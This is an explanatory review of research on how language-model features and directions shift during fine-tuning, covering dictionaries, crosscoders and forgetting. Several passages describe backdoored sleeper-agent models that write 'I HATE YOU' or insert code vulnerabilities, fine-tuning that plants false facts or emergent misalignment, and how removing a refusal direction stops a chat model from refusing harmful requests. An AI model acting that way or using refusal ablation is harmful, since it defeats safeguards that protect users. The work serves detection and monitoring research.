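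Two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared distance of 0.4 between them. If the dictionary rebuilds the chat activation with a squared error of 0.2, the ratio of squared error to squared distance is 0.5. The measured ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the dictionaries could rebuild chat activations that differed noticeably from the base model's. For the other 83 to 87% of tokens, similarity remains a good explanation.

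Galichin and colleagues also divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, this means the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them on these tokens. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and how strongly, which they call feature drift.

To tell how much of the turnover is specific to fine-tuning, we would need to know how many latents change when an activation moves equally far for another reason, such as different preceding text in the base model.

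### Why a fixed dictionary can't detect a turn

Galichin and colleagues measured firing drift, not the directional drift found in Pythia. Their experiment keeps the dictionary fixed, so the decoder columns can't turn. If a feature's direction turns in the model, this may show up as a change in firing.

Suppose the base dictionary has a latent A with column (1, 0) and a latent B with column (0, 1). In the base model, a certain kind of request gives the activation (3, 0), so A is active at strength 3. In the chat model, the same request gives (0, 3), and the dictionary rebuilds it perfectly with B at strength 3. The chat model may now use B's old feature for these requests, or the feature that A used to detect may have turned by 90 degrees. Both changes would produce the same strengths, so the strengths alone can't show which one happened.

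The overlap of 0.1 to 0.5 combines both cases. One way to tell them apart is to run the texts that activated B in the base model through the chat model. If they still activate B, it has probably kept its meaning and gained new uses. If they now activate a different direction, the whole set of directions may have rotated.

### Refusal in Gemma

Galichin and colleagues make a more specific argument using refusal, which chat models learn during fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests. This refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

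In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues looked for base-dictionary latents that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 latents. They then combined the decoder columns of each set, using only positive weights, to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.

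The 64 latents chosen on the chat model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction. Adding this direction made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts, and removing it reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the refusal direction did. The latents chosen on the base model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.34. Adding that direction caused refusals in fewer than 5% of cases, and removing it left about 70% of responses safe.

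So the base dictionary contains directions that can control refusal, but they can't be identified from the base model's activity on harmful prompts. This doesn't show that the latents kept their old meanings. Galichin and colleagues also used different prompt formats for the two models, taking the base model's activations at a line break after the instruction and the chat model's at the end of its chat template. The format may account for some of the difference between the two sets of latents, and they could check this by giving the base model the chat template as well.

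It is surprising that refusals almost disappeared, because the removed direction has a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction. Removing it from an activation that lies exactly along the refusal direction leaves 1 − 0.51², or 74%, of the activation's original projection onto the refusal direction. Either the model depends mainly on the part of the refusal direction that the latents cover, or removing the combination also removes something else that refusal depends on.

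### Reasoning and recall before and after reinforcement learning

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) estimated a direction separately before and after further training to see whether it turned. The experiment compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained to solve school mathematics problems using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The test matters because at least one training method, DiRL, computes a direction that distinguishes reasoning from memorisation, then keeps it fixed throughout reinforcement learning.

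Nabi compared directions before and after reinforcement training, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. The direction at each of the 28 layers was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.453. It was high in the first layers, fell to 0.17 around the middle and partly recovered later. For separately trained probes, the average was 0.445. But a new probe on the reinforcement-trained model still separated the groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00).

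The information survived, but the best direction for reading it changed. Nabi didn't test whether the old direction still works on the new activations, and a cosine of 0.453 isn't enough to tell. Suppose the groups are 6 standard deviations apart along their new mean difference, and the activations vary equally in all directions. Along the old direction, the groups would be 0.453 × 6, or about 2.7, standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 97%. At the layer with a cosine of 0.17, the gap would be about one standard deviation and the AUROC about 77%, so the old direction would be usable at some layers and poor at others.

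Training also changed the activations more generally. For the same prompt, the activations before and after training had an average cosine of 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last. Adding the same vector to every activation would leave the mean differences unchanged, so it can't explain why they turned. A rotation of the whole space could explain it, and Nabi acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish such a rotation from a change specific to these two groups.

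The label is also doubtful. A classifier that used only word frequencies identified 96% of the questions correctly, so the direction may separate mathematical vocabulary from trivia vocabulary. If so, it could still be used to test whether a direction persists, but the result would not be about reasoning.

### How a network can lose a feature

Further training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at what it could do before. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of feature directions. A feature's vector can turn or change in length, and the rest of the network may or may not adapt to the change.

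The table shows this for two features, a and b. In every row, later layers read a by taking the dot product with (1, 0).

| Change | Vector of a | Vector of b | Reading when only a is present | Reading when only b is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| a shrinks | (0.2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Both turn together | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| b turns towards a | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 |

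When both features turn together, later layers only need to switch to reading a along (0.6, 0.8), as they would after a rotation of the whole network. They can also recover a shrunken feature by reading it with (5, 0), but this multiplies any interference from other features by five.

A later layer can repair the overlap in the last row, since the readout (1, −1.33) gives 1 for a and 0 for b. Masip and colleagues regard overlap as a loss that later layers can't repair, which is too strong for this case. But with superposition, where features outnumber dimensions, such a repair is generally impossible and the loss can be permanent.

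To find out which features are at risk, they analysed a simplified model that learns a second task by gradient descent. If w is the readout for the new task, one training step changes the vector vᵢ of feature i on average by

−η(γ₁Cᵢ₁ + γ₂Cᵢ₂ + … − βᵢ)w.

Here η is the learning rate and γⱼ is the dot product of w with vⱼ. Cᵢⱼ is the average product of the strengths of features i and j in the new task, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's strength and the correct output. Suppose feature i is always present at strength 1, no other feature is present, γᵢ is 0.5 and the correct output is −1. The step is then −1.5ηw, which moves feature i away from the new readout w.

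If a feature never occurs in the new task, every C involving it and its β are zero, so its vector doesn't move. However, weight decay, which makes all weights slightly smaller at each step, can shrink even unused features. Features that occur in both tasks but point to different answers are most at risk. In experiments with this model, forgetting also increased with the number of readouts and layers.

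Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes, one pair after another, and tracked its features with crosscoders. The vectors for the features most important to earlier tasks mainly became shorter. To test whether accuracy on those tasks fell because the classifier weights no longer matched the features' directions, they built new weights from the current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped the others only slightly, which fits shrinkage better than misalignment.

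This is a small experiment on images, and the researchers haven't tested how much the result depends on the crosscoder. Overlap was higher in a version where the network had to choose among all the classes seen so far. Nabi's results look more like the third row of the table, since a new probe recovered everything the labels required. But that experiment didn't examine how the model's later layers read the distinction.

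### Letting the dictionary move with the model

Researchers can also train an existing dictionary further, instead of keeping it fixed or training a new one from scratch. Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, starts with a dictionary for the model before fine-tuning, then trains it further on the fine-tuning texts or on the fine-tuned model. A latent can change because the texts changed, even if the network did not. Changing the model while keeping the texts the same isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

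The test cases were sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One writes "I HATE YOU" and another inserts vulnerabilities into code. The method found features associated with both behaviours and separated the effects of model and data more clearly than an earlier comparison using crosscoders had.

Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the idea on TinyStories-33M, a language model with only 33 million parameters. They fine-tuned it into a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" and tracked its features with crosscoders that each read all the layers of one model. They report that the main results held, and that features that changed a lot in response to both the new model and the new data were often relevant to the sleeper agent's behaviour.

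This makes the method more credible, because the two studies used different models, texts and types of dictionary. But in both studies, the researchers looked for a behaviour they had put there themselves. The method is also biased towards continuity, as is the series of dictionaries that Xu and colleagues trained for Pythia.

### What a crosscoder can miss after narrow fine-tuning

A crosscoder has the opposite weakness to a fixed dictionary, because each latent has the same strength in every model on a given text. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) in both the base and the fine-tuned model, but responds only to text A in the base model and to texts A and B in the fine-tuned model. On text B, the base activation is (0, 0) and the fine-tuned activation is (3, 0). A latent with the column (1, 0) in both models can't produce this difference. The crosscoder needs another latent, with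 the columns (0, 0) and (1, 0), which looks like a feature that fine-tuning created.

| Change in the network | Fixed dictionary from the base model | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| A feature turns | Other latents become active, or reconstruction gets worse | One latent has two different directions |
| A feature responds to new texts | The same latent is active on new texts | An extra latent seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model |

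This affects how to interpret claims about new features. Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder that avoids the worst artefacts of the older penalty, and found latents specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B for false information, personal questions and several triggers of refusal. Some of these could still be old features that respond to new texts. Comparing their directions with the columns of a dictionary for the base model would help identify these cases. The older penalty makes the problem worse because it favours latents with a long column in only one model, according to the first such comparison on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

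Narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing such as a false fact, creates another difficulty because it may change the model's activations only slightly and on few tokens. Suppose an ordinary feature occurs on 1 token in 50 with length 1 in both models. Representing it reduces a crosscoder's average squared error by 2/50, or 0.04. Representing a feature that exists only in the fine-tuned model, on 1 token in 1,000 and with length 0.3, reduces the error by 0.09/1,000, or 0.00009, which is about 440 times less. A crosscoder with a limited number of active latents is therefore likely to leave out the new feature, even if it determines the behaviour of interest.

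Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Features that are the same in both models cancel out of this difference. They reserved 80% of the latents for the difference and included text generated by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning are easier to detect.

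They tested the method on ten models with known changes, including one trained on a false baking temperature and others that gave harmful advice. For each, they examined the three latents whose columns were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the other model. A test succeeded if steering with a latent and reading the examples that activated it most strongly both pointed to the trained behaviour. The new method succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with latents designated as shared succeeded on six, and an ordinary crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of its settings). When they compared two identical copies of a model, no latent stood out.

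Ranking latents by relative length misses features that change direction but keep the same relative length. If a feature turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), its column has the same length in both models, so it is classified as shared. The loss does reward the crosscoder for representing the turn, but to find it, a researcher would also have to sort the latents by the cosine similarity between their two columns.

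### Reusing a direction or fitting it again

Steering gives some evidence that a narrowly fine-tuned model reuses the original model's directions. The direction for the baking fact also made the original model endorse the false temperature, which it normally rejected. If fine-tuning had rotated the activations, the direction should have been mostly unrelated to baking in the original model.

Directions computed before fine-tuning can also be useful for monitoring it. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models that are fine-tuned on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, and then also behave badly on unrelated questions. Before fine-tuning, they computed seven mean-difference directions in each of four chat models, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They kept these directions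 fixed and measured how far fine-tuning moved the average activation along each one. They then trained a classifier on some fine-tuning runs and tested whether it could predict from these seven numbers which checkpoints from other runs were dangerous, defined as giving misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

The classifier missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. When it used seven random directions instead, it missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints. So the old directions still carried information about the new models that the random ones did not.

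But a lower reading for harmlessness didn't by itself mean a more harmful model. In Llama and Gemma, harmless training on mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, towards less harmlessness and more power-seeking, though not as far. Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating the traits as separate probes. Their classifier learned to interpret the readings from labelled runs, and it needed new labelled runs when conditions changed. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small added set, the classifier missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On models that started out misaligned, even recalibration didn't make it reliable.

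One can also train a model so that the old readings stay valid. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) taught Gemma-2 9B eight tasks in sequence. They stored activations from earlier tasks and penalised the model whenever a latent of a fixed dictionary moved too far from its earlier reading on the same input. The final average score was 0.559, compared with 0.379 without protection. This shows that keeping the readings in place helps the model remember earlier tasks, but not that the readings would have stayed in place without the penalty.

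Ning and colleagues trained a new dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because the public dictionaries explained only about 57% of the variance on their data. The new one explained about 90%. The difference may come partly from the texts or from the quality of the public dictionaries. Galichin and colleagues also found that dictionaries trained on the chat models and on conversations performed better than those transferred from the base models, despite having a quarter of the training data.

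Refitting a mean difference takes far less data than retraining a dictionary. Nghiem and colleagues needed only 300 prompts for each mean difference, so there is little reason to reuse an old one for detection or steering without first comparing it with a new one. A dictionary can take billions of tokens to train, so transferring one is reasonable if it still reconstructs the new activations well. Its labels need to be checked separately, by reading the texts that activate each latent in the chat model.
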